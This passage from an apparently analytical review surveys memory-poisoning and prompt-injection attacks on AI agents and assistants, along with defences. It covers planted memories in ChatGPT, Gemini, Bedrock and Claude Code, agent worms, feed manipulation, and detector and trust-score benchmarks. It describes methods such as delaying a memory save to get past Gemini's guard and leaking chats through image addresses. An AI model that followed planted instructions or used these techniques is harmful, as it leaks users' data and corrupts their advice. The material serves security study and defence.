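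With the tampered model, the rates were 44.2% for Gemini and 43.2% for GPT, counting only pictures in which the model had succeeded in planting the logo. The logo was invisible before editing and visible afterwards in 31.2% of those pictures for Gemini and 33.2% for GPT. The paper's headline figure of 32.2% is the average of the last two rates.

All these rates are for favourable requests, because Sun and colleagues selected edits that suited each logo. Relevance matters here, as it does for stored profiles. A hidden Mercedes-Benz logo appeared in 45% of pictures when the user asked for a car, but in only 4% when the user asked for a bag. Success also depended on a fairly plain background and fell sharply in more complex pictures. The researchers judged invisibility with a formula for the smallest difference people can usually see, rather than by asking viewers.

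They also tested a defence that finds the plain background and has a small image model redraw it before the editing step. Afterwards, 87.4% of pictures from the dishonest service and 92.3% of those from the tampered model had no logo. The paper's discussion of the Apple logo suggests that this was checked after editing. If so, many of those pictures would have had no logo even without the defence, and with Gemini and the dishonest service, the defence would have reduced the attack's success from 52.3% to about 12.6%. That is still a large reduction, but redrawing can also change details that the user wanted to keep.

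### Weaker evidence from VagueGAN

Faisal and Jhuma (2025), in *VagueGAN*, make a similar claim about two older kinds of image model. The first is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. They added a third network that makes small changes to 30% of the training inputs. They then extracted an outline from the poisoned generator's picture and used it to guide the second model, Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. They conclude that the poison still influences the final picture.

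The evidence for that conclusion is a few pairs of example images. The clean and poisoned runs also used different methods to extract the outline, so the extraction method, rather than the poison, may explain the differences between the final pictures.

Faisal and Jhuma's main result, an effect of 0.0236, comes from the generator alone. They put a small patch in the input picture and measured how much the output changed in the same place. Because the generator works from that picture, the patch might well affect the output even without poisoning, and they give no figure for a clean generator.

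VagueGAN also reports that a standard detector found only 10.5% of the poisoned examples. The detector flagged a tenth of all examples, and 30% of those it flagged were poisoned, the same share as in the full set, so random flagging would have done about as well. The poison may have been well hidden, but there may also have been very little to find. VagueGAN is therefore much weaker evidence than the logo study that poison can pass from one image model to another.

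### Entries that keep themselves in memory

Poison can also persist by influencing what the system recalls or saves next. This might happen in the self-improving procedures described earlier if each successful run led the agent to keep a bad step. *Zombie Agents* (2026) studies a more deliberate version, aimed at agents that update their long-term memory as they work.

The poison enters through a web page, as in the attacks described earlier, and later causes the agent to use its tools in ways the user did not authorise. How it persists in between depends on the type of memory. A sliding-window memory keeps only the most recent material, so an entry disappears unless the agent writes it again. In a memory with retrieval, an entry can stay in the store indefinitely but has no effect unless it seems relevant to a later task. *Zombie Agents* therefore uses one method to keep the poison from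 being cut off in a sliding window and another to keep it from being filtered out during retrieval. The paper concludes that checking each session's input for malicious instructions is not enough, because a single exposure can lead to lasting control.

Poison can persist in this way without the number of poisoned entries growing. A single entry that the agent keeps rewriting may do as much harm as many copies.

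### How early likes bring in more planted posts

On a social media platform, a user's record of likes is also a stored artefact, since the platform uses it to choose later posts. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, consider an AI agent that manages someone's account and likes posts on their behalf. They used a simplified version of OASIS, a social media simulator, which scores each post as follows:

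s(u, p) = cos(u, p) × (1 + average of cos(p, q) over recently liked posts q)

Here u is the embedding of the user's profile and p is the embedding of the post. Before the agent likes anything, the score depends only on how well a post matches the profile. After that, posts similar to the last five liked posts get a higher score.

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted one has 0.68, so the ordinary post ranks higher at first. If the agent then likes several other planted posts, the planted post might have a similarity of 0.95 to them, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary post. The scores become 0.68 × 1.95 ≈ 1.33 for the planted post and 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28 for the ordinary one, so the planted post now ranks higher.

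The attacker knows the user's profile and adds all the planted posts at once, in five groups. The first group closely matches the profile, and each later group matches it a little less but stays similar to the one before, so likes for one group help the next. Xing and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that this can work down to a similarity of σ/(2 − σ²), where σ is the similarity of the lowest-ranked ordinary post that would make the candidate list. With σ = 0.8, the limit is about 0.59. One assumption is that the agent prefers planted posts to the ordinary posts at the bottom of the list.

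The experiments used 50 simulated users, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each of 400 rounds, the system selected the 100 posts with the highest scores and showed the agent ten of them, chosen at random. The table gives averages per user, rounded to whole numbers, with the fastest takeover first.

| Model that ran the agent | First round in which the last group filled half the feed | Planted posts that became candidates despite low similarity to the profile | Likes for those posts |
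|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 188 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 37 |

The attack worked even when a model liked the planted posts about as often as ordinary ones, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did. GPT-5.4 liked the planted posts more often, at rates of 7.3–10.7% depending on their style, compared with 5.9% for ordinary posts.

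Xing and colleagues also tested an OpenClaw agent whose session they restarted every round, so it remembered no earlier posts. Planted posts again filled much of the feed. Clearing the agent's own memory would therefore not stop this attack, because the influence comes from the likes the platform has saved.

The "half the feed" measure overstates how completely the planted posts took over. The last group had only 40 posts, so even if all of them were among the 100 candidates, an average feed of ten would contain four of them. The column records the first time five appeared together, which could have happened by chance.

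Some of the later planted posts might also have appeared without the likes. The simulator removed each post once the agent had liked it and added no new ones. An agent that liked 10% of what it saw would remove about 400 posts over the run, many of them good matches for the profile, making room for weaker matches. When the researchers gave past likes more weight, the later groups appeared sooner, which supports the feedback explanation. But a real platform constantly adds posts and may also factor in popularity, age and the behaviour of other users, and the simulation included none of this. The planted posts also made up about 9% of the available posts, a share that would be hard to reach on a large platform.

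### Worms that pass between agents

An agent that can both save notes and write messages can pass poison to other agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) call such an attack a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. The attack doesn't need a conventional software flaw, because the agent has permission to take every step.

The attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a shared channel. The agent saves the instructions, or its own version of them, in a file that the system later reloads. The reloaded instructions influence the agent's next actions, and the agent may post a message that contains them. Another agent reads and saves that message, and the process repeats without any person having to click on anything or send another message.

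Zha and Wang describe the dangerous pattern as a sequence of three events:

write of untrusted content → later reading by the model → high-risk action

They argue that the second event deserves more attention than it usually gets. Security rules tend to treat writing as the threat to a system's integrity and reading as a threat to privacy, but when a language model reads untrusted text, that text can change what the system does next.

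One study examined three open-source agent frameworks, which it leaves unnamed while the developers work on fixes. It found 31 kinds of stored content that could carry the poison. The frameworks load 26 of them as part of the user's message and five as part of the system prompt. The study reports that agents followed planted instructions more often when they appeared in the user's message, but it leaves detailed figures for a later version. One possible reason is that models treat the user's message as a direct request and the system prompt as background.

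Zha and Wang report chains of three transfers between agents on different frameworks, which shows that a worm can cross from one product to another. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many others each infected agent infects. If a message appears in a channel with 20 other agents and each has a 10% chance of becoming infected, one agent infects two more on average, and the worm grows. With five other agents, the average is 0.5, and the worm will probably die out.

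One proposed defence includes typed memory promotion, which allows only structured, low-authority entries into the memory that an agent loads automatically. For example, an agent could add a meeting date to this memory in a date field, but not a free-form summary, which might contain hidden instructions. A structured entry can still be false, but it has much less room for instructions to copy a message to other agents.

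The drawback is that agents can no longer automatically use free-form summaries as trusted memory. This matters most for agents such as HERMES, which loads a file of prose notes at the start of every session. Zha and Wang say that their defence as a whole still allows ordinary work. It also locks configuration files, stops agents from reloading content that an attacker may have influenced, and limits what an agent can do after it reads outside material. They prove that these measures together prevent a worm from completing its cycle. The proof assumes that labels stay attached to untrusted content wherever it goes, but agents often lose such labels when they summarise.

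## Has this happened in real products?

Most of the figures so far come from benchmarks, simulations and systems that researchers set up themselves. The evidence from real products is thinner and can be sorted into three grades. In a demonstration, a researcher poisons a product, usually on their own account. In an attempt in the wild, someone tries to poison strangers' assistants. Harm is confirmed when investigators can show that a real user lost money, data or something else of value because of a poisoned entry. Researchers have published many demonstrations since 2024, and Microsoft has documented attempts, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers who ran the main demonstrations report a confirmed victim.

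### ChatGPT, 2024

In May 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that outside content could add entries to ChatGPT's new memory feature. His post on the blog Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, covers three routes: a Google document linked to the chat, an uploaded image and a web page that ChatGPT opened. The document and image routes both worked. ChatGPT saved each bullet point in the document as a separate memory and recalled them in a new conversation. The user only had to refer to the document in a chat, although a "Memory updated" notice then appeared above the reply.

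The web page was harder to use because ChatGPT read it but at first refused to save anything to memory. Rehberger found two unreliable ways round this and concluded that the refusal was a tendency of the model. No software rule blocked the memory tool once outside content had entered the chat. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

In June, he sent OpenAI a more damaging version, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time, the stored memory was an instruction to send everything the user typed, and every reply, to the attacker's server. ChatGPT loaded its memories into each new conversation, so the leak continued long after the user had left the malicious page. To send the text, ChatGPT tried to display an image from that server and included the conversation in the image's address.

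OpenAI had partly blocked this kind of leak in the web version in December 2023, but the Mac app still allowed it until a fix in September 2024. The fix closed the route by which data leaked, but Rehberger stressed that a website or document could still save memories of any kind.

### Gemini, 2025

To guard against this attack, Google's Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing outside content. Rehberger got past this guard in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* by delaying the save until the user's next message, a method that Dash and colleagues later called conditional command insertion.

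He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini end the summary with a condition for saving certain facts, followed by an offer to tell him more. When he accepted the offer, Gemini treated his reply as a request to save the facts. It saved that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat, and it used this information when he asked how old he was. An attentive user could have caught this, because the condition was visible in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the entries.

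Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. It left open whether the product team would change anything, and Rehberger's post doesn't mention a fix. The low rating is easier to defend for likelihood than for impact, because a false entry about someone's medical condition or bank account could matter a great deal to them.

OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, dates the demonstration to February 2025. The profile Rehberger describes was his own, although the entry's headline could suggest a criminal attack. Anyone who counts entries in such databases as evidence of real attacks should first check for demonstrations like this one.

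### Amazon Bedrock, 2025

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which is about stored session summaries. Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel chatbot with Amazon Bedrock Agents and kept Amazon's standard prompts. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise it, then adds the summary to the system prompt of the user's later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

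The victim in this demonstration had to give the chatbot a link supplied by the attacker. The page listed national parks and their nearest airports, and also contained invisible text. The chatbot answered the victim's question normally because the invisible text was unrelated to the question. The text took effect only when the session ended and the page went to the summarising model as part of the conversation. Forged formatting made the attacker's words look like part of Amazon's instructions for writing summaries. The standard instructions also require the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably made it less likely to leave out the planted text.

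The model put the attacker's instruction in the summary under a heading it had made up, "validation goal". When the victim returned days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and quietly sent the details to the attacker's server.

Lu and Chen used a live platform, but not an application with real customers. They also left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, switched off. They do not consider the result a flaw in Bedrock, and they report no change to the product. Amazon's representatives told them that Guardrails, with its policy against prompt attacks, provides effective protection, but Unit 42 describes no test of this claim. The practical risk depends heavily on how many developers leave the filter off, and neither company gives a figure.

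### Claude Code, 2026

Cisco researchers Idan Habler and Amy Chang attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a method they called MemoryTrap. *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Help Net Security's April 2026 interview with Habler, describes the attack as recently disclosed and already fixed.

The attack starts with a routine job. A developer asks Claude to set up a project downloaded from the internet, and Claude offers to install the software packages it needs. The developer approves the installation and accepts a dialog about trusting the project. Installing a package can run code on the computer, a weakness that attackers knew about long before coding agents existed. The attacker's code then made three changes:

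- It overwrote the memory file of every project on the machine. Claude loaded the first 200 lines of such a file into its system prompt.
- It edited a global settings file so that text of the attacker's choosing reached Claude before every prompt.
- It altered the command that starts Claude, so that automatic memory came back on even if the developer had disabled it.

Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to keep an API key, which works like a password for an online service. Claude recommended putting it directly in the project's shared code and gave no warning.

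MemoryTrap needs a much stronger attacker than the other demonstrations, because the attacker's own program writes to the memory files instead of getting the model to save something. An attacker who can run programs on a developer's computer can often steal files and passwords without touching the agent's memory, so the demonstration is better evidence of how long a break-in can keep affecting an agent than of how one begins. Anthropic took a similar view, telling Cisco that Claude Code fully trusts the user of the machine, which in practice includes any program running under that user's account, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

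Anthropic nevertheless removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Habler and Chang say this significantly reduces the problem, but they give no measurements from the new version and mention no change to the settings file. The benefit may also be smaller than it sounds. In the worm study, which used other frameworks, agents obeyed planted text less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

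Habler goes further in the interview, saying that one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Cisco's demonstration supports persistence across sessions and projects on a single machine, but for spread to colleagues it only lists what an attacker might do.

### How far the demonstrations reach

None of these accounts includes a fix that keeps an attacker's text out of the store. OpenAI and Anthropic limited what a stored entry could do, Amazon pointed to a filter that developers can switch on, and Google made no commitment. Products change quickly, so a demonstration from 2024 is poor evidence about the same product today. The manual tests by Pulipaka and colleagues in 2026 are better evidence, and in those tests ChatGPT and Claude still saved planted memories.

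Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, using material such as emails and calendar invitations. Their five classes of threat include permanent memory poisoning. Nelson's *ChatGPT's memory feature supercharges prompt injection* describes ZombieAgent, an attack in which the security company Radware combined ChatGPT's memory with its links to services such as email.

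Forcepoint's travel-assistant case from August 2026 is hypothetical. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan asks readers to suppose that a company's assistant visits a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake emergency booking service, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, an employee with a cancelled flight asks for help, and the assistant recommends the fake service.

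Faizan illustrates this with a short program, which he labels a concept and not a full attack. The program contains no language model. Its memory step searches for phrases that he also wrote into the attacker's page, and its "vulnerable agent" repeats whatever the memory step saved. A model might well make the same mistake, but the program doesn't test this, because Faizan wrote it so that writing, retrieval and use would all succeed. Forcepoint sells security software, and the article also proposes a scoring system for risky memories. TechRadar's headline, *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, makes the exercise sound more like an experimental finding than it was.

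### An entry on OWASP's list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, includes this risk in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications as ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes the category as attacker-controlled content that enters an agent's memory or context and that the agent continues to trust. The article treats persistence as the defining feature.

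The same article presents MemoryTrap as a clear example of ASI06. Its author helps lead work on that entry and also took part in the Cisco research, so this classification is not an independent endorsement. OWASP describes the whole list as the work of more than 100 experts and practitioners. The inclusion of memory poisoning is good evidence that specialists take it seriously, but it does not show how often such attacks happen.

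### What Microsoft found in the wild

The best evidence of attempts outside research comes from Microsoft (2026). In February, its security researchers reported that companies' marketers were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in visitors' assistants.

Most major assistants accept web links that open a chat with a prompt already filled in. A company can put such a link behind a button on its blog. When a reader clicks it, their assistant opens and receives a prompt to summarise the article and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including a free code package called CiteMET, whose promoters describe it as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

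Unlike the poisoned documents in the demonstrations, the planted text here arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft says one of its protections is to separate user instructions from external content, but that should do little against this kind of text. Users can see the full prompt by hovering over the button and reading the link, though few are likely to.

The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. (The post's opening summary gives the totals as "over 50" prompts and 14 industries.) One of the companies was a security vendor. According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers.

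These numbers measure attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people received or clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice, are hypothetical.

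The count also covers only links that appeared in email, so it misses buttons whose links nobody emailed. All 50 prompts contained an explicit command to remember something or to apply it in future. A search of links would not find a plausible false statement in an ordinary document.

### Do attackers use it yet?

Attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly, according to *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), a November feature on the technology site IT Pro that draws on David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia. But Microsoft had written nine months earlier that the practice already appeared to be widespread.

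The two accounts mostly fit together because they concern different groups. Microsoft found legitimate businesses looking for free promotion, whereas a head of threat intelligence is more likely to have criminals and spies in mind. The technique could be fairly common among marketers and still be rare among criminals. If a company that secretly edits a stranger's assistant counts as an attacker, as it arguably should, the accounts conflict somewhat about scale. But 50 prompts in 60 days is weak support for the word "widespread", particularly without a total to compare it with.

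These attacks are hard to count, and O'Flaherty's report is an expert judgement rather than a tally. A victim who follows a bad recommendation may never suspect the assistant. If they do, they still have to trace the advice to an entry saved weeks earlier. The lack of confirmed victims in these accounts is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. The marketers' attempts are easier to find because anyone can read the instruction in the link.

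## Can poisoned content be stopped before it is stored?

The fixes that followed the product demonstrations mostly limited what a stored entry could do, rather than preventing poisoned content from being stored. To prevent that, developers can scan documents before the model reads them, use the system prompt to tell the model what not to save, mark outside text as untrusted, and check each entry the model proposes to save. A document scanner can examine the attacker's full text but can't determine how the model will interpret it, while the final check examines the finished entry, often without the source document.

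### Scanning the incoming document

Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for ordinary prompt injection on harmless inputs and on attacks from their MPBench benchmark. They then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. The table gives percentages.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
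|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard, did best. It caught 67.67% of attacks and flagged only 1% of harmless inputs, but it caught strong-signal attacks at twice the rate of weak-signal ones. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks.

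Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 documents were poisoned, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of them and flag about 999 clean ones, so roughly 94% of its alarms would be false.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is therefore structural. The overall rates changed little, but PIGuard's detection rate on weak-signal attacks rose from 18% to 47%, and CommandSans's false alarms fell from 45% to under 9%. More strikingly, all three detectors ended up catching 42–47% of weak-signal attacks, which looks like a ceiling. They may catch even fewer real attacks, because a detector can learn the style of the benchmark's templates.

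A text filter cannot detect a plausible false fact from its wording alone. In the earlier example, a network guide sends staff to a certain site to re-enter their passwords. That sentence is true and useful if the company owns the site, but poison if an attacker has registered it. A filter that reads only the sentence will return the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, it needs information from outside the document, such as a list of the company's own addresses. Dash and colleagues similarly argue that a defence has to judge such an entry against what the agent is authorised to store and act on.

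Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a scanner that looks for planted text in a document and removes it. The best model they tried, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the text. However, their attack surrounds every false memory with wording designed to make the assistant save it, which gives a scanner something to recognise. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a scanner would find a false statement without such wording.

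They also looked for signs of the attack in the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to separate poisoned documents from clean ones. The study scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to pass 0.95.

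A company that uses another firm's model through an online service usually can't access the model's activations, so it can't run a probe. A probe built for one model also fails on another, with scores of 0.48–0.54, unless somebody first aligns the two sets of activations. The better of two alignment methods raised the scores to 0.74–0.85. This kind of probe can detect an attack in a document without showing whether the model will follow it. In a small test, GPT-OSS-20B's attention to the planted text was noticeable, but the model saved none of it.

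### Instructions and markings

The next two controls change what the model reads alongside the document. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on assistants that save their own memories:

- **Simple instructions** tell the assistant not to form memories because outside content asks it to.
- **Optimised instructions** start from the same idea, but an automated method called GEPA repeatedly rewrites them in response to attacks that evade them.
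- **Marking** puts outside content between tags that label it untrusted, with a strict reminder not to save anything from inside the tags.
- **Marking with simple instructions** combines the two.

They attacked each defence twice, once with the template described earlier and once with an adaptive version produced by rerunning the same search with access to the defended prompt. The table gives write rates for behaviour goals as percentages, with the basic attack before the slash and the adaptive attack after it.

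| Model | No defence (basic only) | Simple instructions | Optimised instructions | Marking | Marking with simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
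| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

Simple instructions stopped the attack completely on Gemini 3.1 Pro and barely affected either GPT model. Optimised instructions kept the basic attack's write rate at or below 6.2% on every model. Against those instructions, the adaptive attack raised the write rate from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6 and from 0.4% to 25.2% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. (The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek, which doesn't match its table.) Success rates for action goals were lower but followed a similar pattern. With optimised instructions, the adaptive attack succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on Kimi and 4.0% on DeepSeek.

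The best defence also varied by model. Marking protected Kimi, where optimised instructions had failed, but it let most attacks through on DeepSeek. If a developer had picked the best of the four defences for each model, the write rate for behaviour goals would have stayed at or below 3.4% under both attacks on five of the six models, with DeepSeek the exception at 25.2%. This is more encouraging than the Kimi figure alone, but developers would need to test the exact model they use and retest whenever it changes. The study did not test optimised instructions together with marking.

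The adaptive figures understate the worst case, because the adaptive attack was often weaker than the basic one. Against simple instructions on Sonnet 4.6, for example, the write rate was 21.0% with the basic attack and 6.6% with the adaptive one. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, or tune the text for a single model.

Instructions seem to interfere little with saves that users request. With simple or optimised instructions, all the models still saved memories at a high rate when a user directly asked. But many useful memories come from documents. The assistant in the opening example learned from a registration form that its user was vegetarian. If it had followed the rule that accompanies marking, it would have saved nothing from the form.

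Labels also help only to the extent that the model acts on them. MPBench labelled much of its planted content as untrusted, but HERMES still stored most of the attacks. Dash and colleagues recommend a narrower saving policy as the simplest first step, and point to OpenClaw, which stored far fewer attacks than HERMES. Their comparison doesn't cover how many genuine facts each agent saved, so it doesn't show how many a narrower policy would lose.

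### Harm that appears only later

Some poisoned entries do no damage until the system combines them with others or a particular situation arises. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, argue that filters at the point of writing have a structural blind spot for such entries. Their benchmark sorts 1,227 attacks into three levels:

- At level 1, the harm is visible in a single entry when the system saves it. For example, a message claims that a company's live service has moved to an address that belongs to the attacker.
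- At level 2, the harm appears only when the system recalls several entries together. One entry says that the company has two environments for running its software, another says that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address, which is the attacker's.
- At level 3, a later context triggers the harm. A saved rule might require a blind copy of each month-end report to go to an outside address, which has no effect until someone prepares that report.

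Gao and colleagues say that a filter at the last two levels must either admit the plausible pieces or block harmless information and ruin the memory's usefulness. They tested 12 defences on ten models with three store designs. One kept whole pieces of text, another split them into separate facts, and the third kept notes and summaries as well. The system retrieved three records for each later question.

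The corruption rate is the share of later answers that matched the attacker's target, so it covers writing, retrieval and use together. The table gives this rate as a percentage for the undefended system and five of the defences.

| Defence | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55 | 45.37 | 51.73 | 76.72 |
| Novelty filter | 43.39 | 41.07 | 20.41 | 54.07 |
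| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 27.65 | 12.57 | 30.38 | 35.11 |
| Consistency check | 20.09 | 4.77 | 22.54 | 27.80 |
| Language model as judge | 17.84 | 12.11 | 22.42 | 19.23 |
| Combined defence | 10.70 | 3.94 | 11.64 | 14.16 |

The consistency check, which compares a new entry with trusted ones already in the store, fits the argument best. It gives each comparison a risk score:

r = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

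Here a measures how many words the two entries share, s indicates a mismatch in details such as web or email addresses, and u indicates wording such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the new entry if r exceeds 0.58 in any comparison. An entry that shares no words with anything in the store can score at most 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, so the check always accepts it. The check can therefore catch an entry that overwrites a known fact, as most level 1 attacks do, but it does little to stop a new rule on a subject the store doesn't cover.

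The novelty filter looks for unfamiliar words and addresses. The combined defence uses both of these checks and also ranks entries from less trusted sources lower during retrieval. Its low rates therefore do not come from write-time filtering alone.

### Must a filter miss it?

The figures for the language model judge contradict the strict version of the claim. The judge, a fairly small model called Qwen3-8B, read each proposed entry with its source label and a summary of the existing store, but had no information about later questions. It still reduced corruption by 75% at level 3, compared with 73% at level 1 and 57% at level 2. More level 3 attacks got through because more of them succeeded without the judge.

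The benchmark's examples suggest why. A level 3 entry takes effect later, but its text often states what it will do, and a rule that sends financial reports to an outside address looks suspicious when it arrives. The level 2 example uses three entries, one of which must contain the attacker's address. A filter has to stop only one entry if the attack depends on all three.

Gao and colleagues' measurements bear this out in part. They removed the poisoned entries from the retrieved set and recorded how far the answer moved away from the attacker's target. For a pair of level 2 entries, they calculated an interaction score:

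Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

The first two terms are the effects of removing each entry alone, and Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both. If the entries worked separately, the individual effects would add up to the joint effect and Ω would be zero. If the attack needed both entries, removing either would have the same effect as removing both, and Ω would equal Δ₁₂. On average, Ω was 0.176 and Δ₁₂ was 0.478, so removing one entry had an average effect of about (0.478 + 0.176) / 2 ≈ 0.33, or roughly two-thirds of the effect of removing both. A filter that catches only one of the two entries would therefore often achieve much of the effect of removing both.

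Gao and colleagues support the claim of a blind spot with an audit of where attacks end up under write-time defences. At level 3, 47.16% of the attacks were stored and recalled, and still pushed the answer towards the attacker's target, compared with 25.79% at level 1. But these figures are averages over defences that include weak filters, so they are poor evidence of what every filter must miss.

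The most prominent evidence on whether the defences also let useful entries through is hard to interpret. With most of the defences, the systems answered about 93–94% of questions correctly when there was no attack, almost the same as without a defence. But these tests included no new entries, only the background facts that the store starts with. The consistency check and novelty filter admit those facts without checking them, so the tests couldn't show whether these two defences block legitimate updates.

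A separate, more informative test removes a necessary fact from the background and supplies it later as a genuine update. Gao and colleagues ran a control that rejects every update. It had a corruption rate of 3.70%, but it answered only 2.20% of the questions correctly. A low corruption rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a filter is good.

Gao and colleagues tuned the adjustable filters to keep 85% of clean memories in a separate set. At that setting, the judge prevented most of the corruption at every level. Their dilemma is better understood as a trade-off between blocking poison and keeping clean memories, and how favourable it is depends on the quality of the reviewer. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, gave one of the worst trade-offs. It reduced overall corruption only to 58.64% and cut accuracy without an attack to 61.28%,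 because web addresses and code look unusual even when they are genuine, while the poison is often fluent prose.

The attacks were fixed in advance, so these results don't show how well the judge would work against an attacker who rewrote entries to get past it.

### Trust scores and the threshold problem

Sunil and colleagues, who re-tested the shared-memory attack on health records, also built a defence that scores each proposed entry for trust from 0 to 1. The score starts from a guard model's assessment of whether the agent's code is safe, is relevant to the question and produces the right answer. Further checks look for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient's identifier to another's. The system stores only entries that score above a threshold, and an entry's trust score falls as it ages.

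The defence was tested against 101 attack queries with two models, each serving as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed entries that reached the scoring stage, where the highest score was 0.4. This kept the memory free of poison but also left it empty, so it was of no use to the agent.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 proposed entries, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Fifty-four of the 82 were poisoned. The rejected entries scored between 0.28 and 0.40.

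Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a defence needs a carefully calibrated threshold. In the Gemini results, however, the poisoned and genuine entries in the store had exactly the same score, so no threshold could have separated them. Any threshold above 0.4, up to the maximum of 1.0, would have admitted all 82. Lowering trust with age doesn't help either, since poisoned and genuine entries of the same age lose trust at the same rate. The score apparently measured the model's confidence in an entry, and the attack had made the model confident in the poisoned ones. Using one model as both agent and guard probably made this worse, because whatever misled the agent could also mislead the guard.

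The scoring could also check answers against the correct ones in the test data, which a hospital wouldn't have, and the poisoned content still got through. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any redirection of a patient's identifier against a database that the agent can't change. This check would rely on a record outside the text instead of a judgement about its wording.

Memory risk scoring, the vendor proposal in Faizan's article, applies a similar idea to assistants in general. It is untested as a defence and would need to avoid the same failure.

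### Auditing changes as the agent saves them

A reviewer can also look at what has changed in the store. StateGuard, which Xu and colleagues designed for agents that pick up risky habits from routine conversations, compares the agent's saved files before and after each interaction. An auditor model judges each changed passage and gives a reason. If it judges a change dangerous, the system restores the earlier text before a later session can use the new version.

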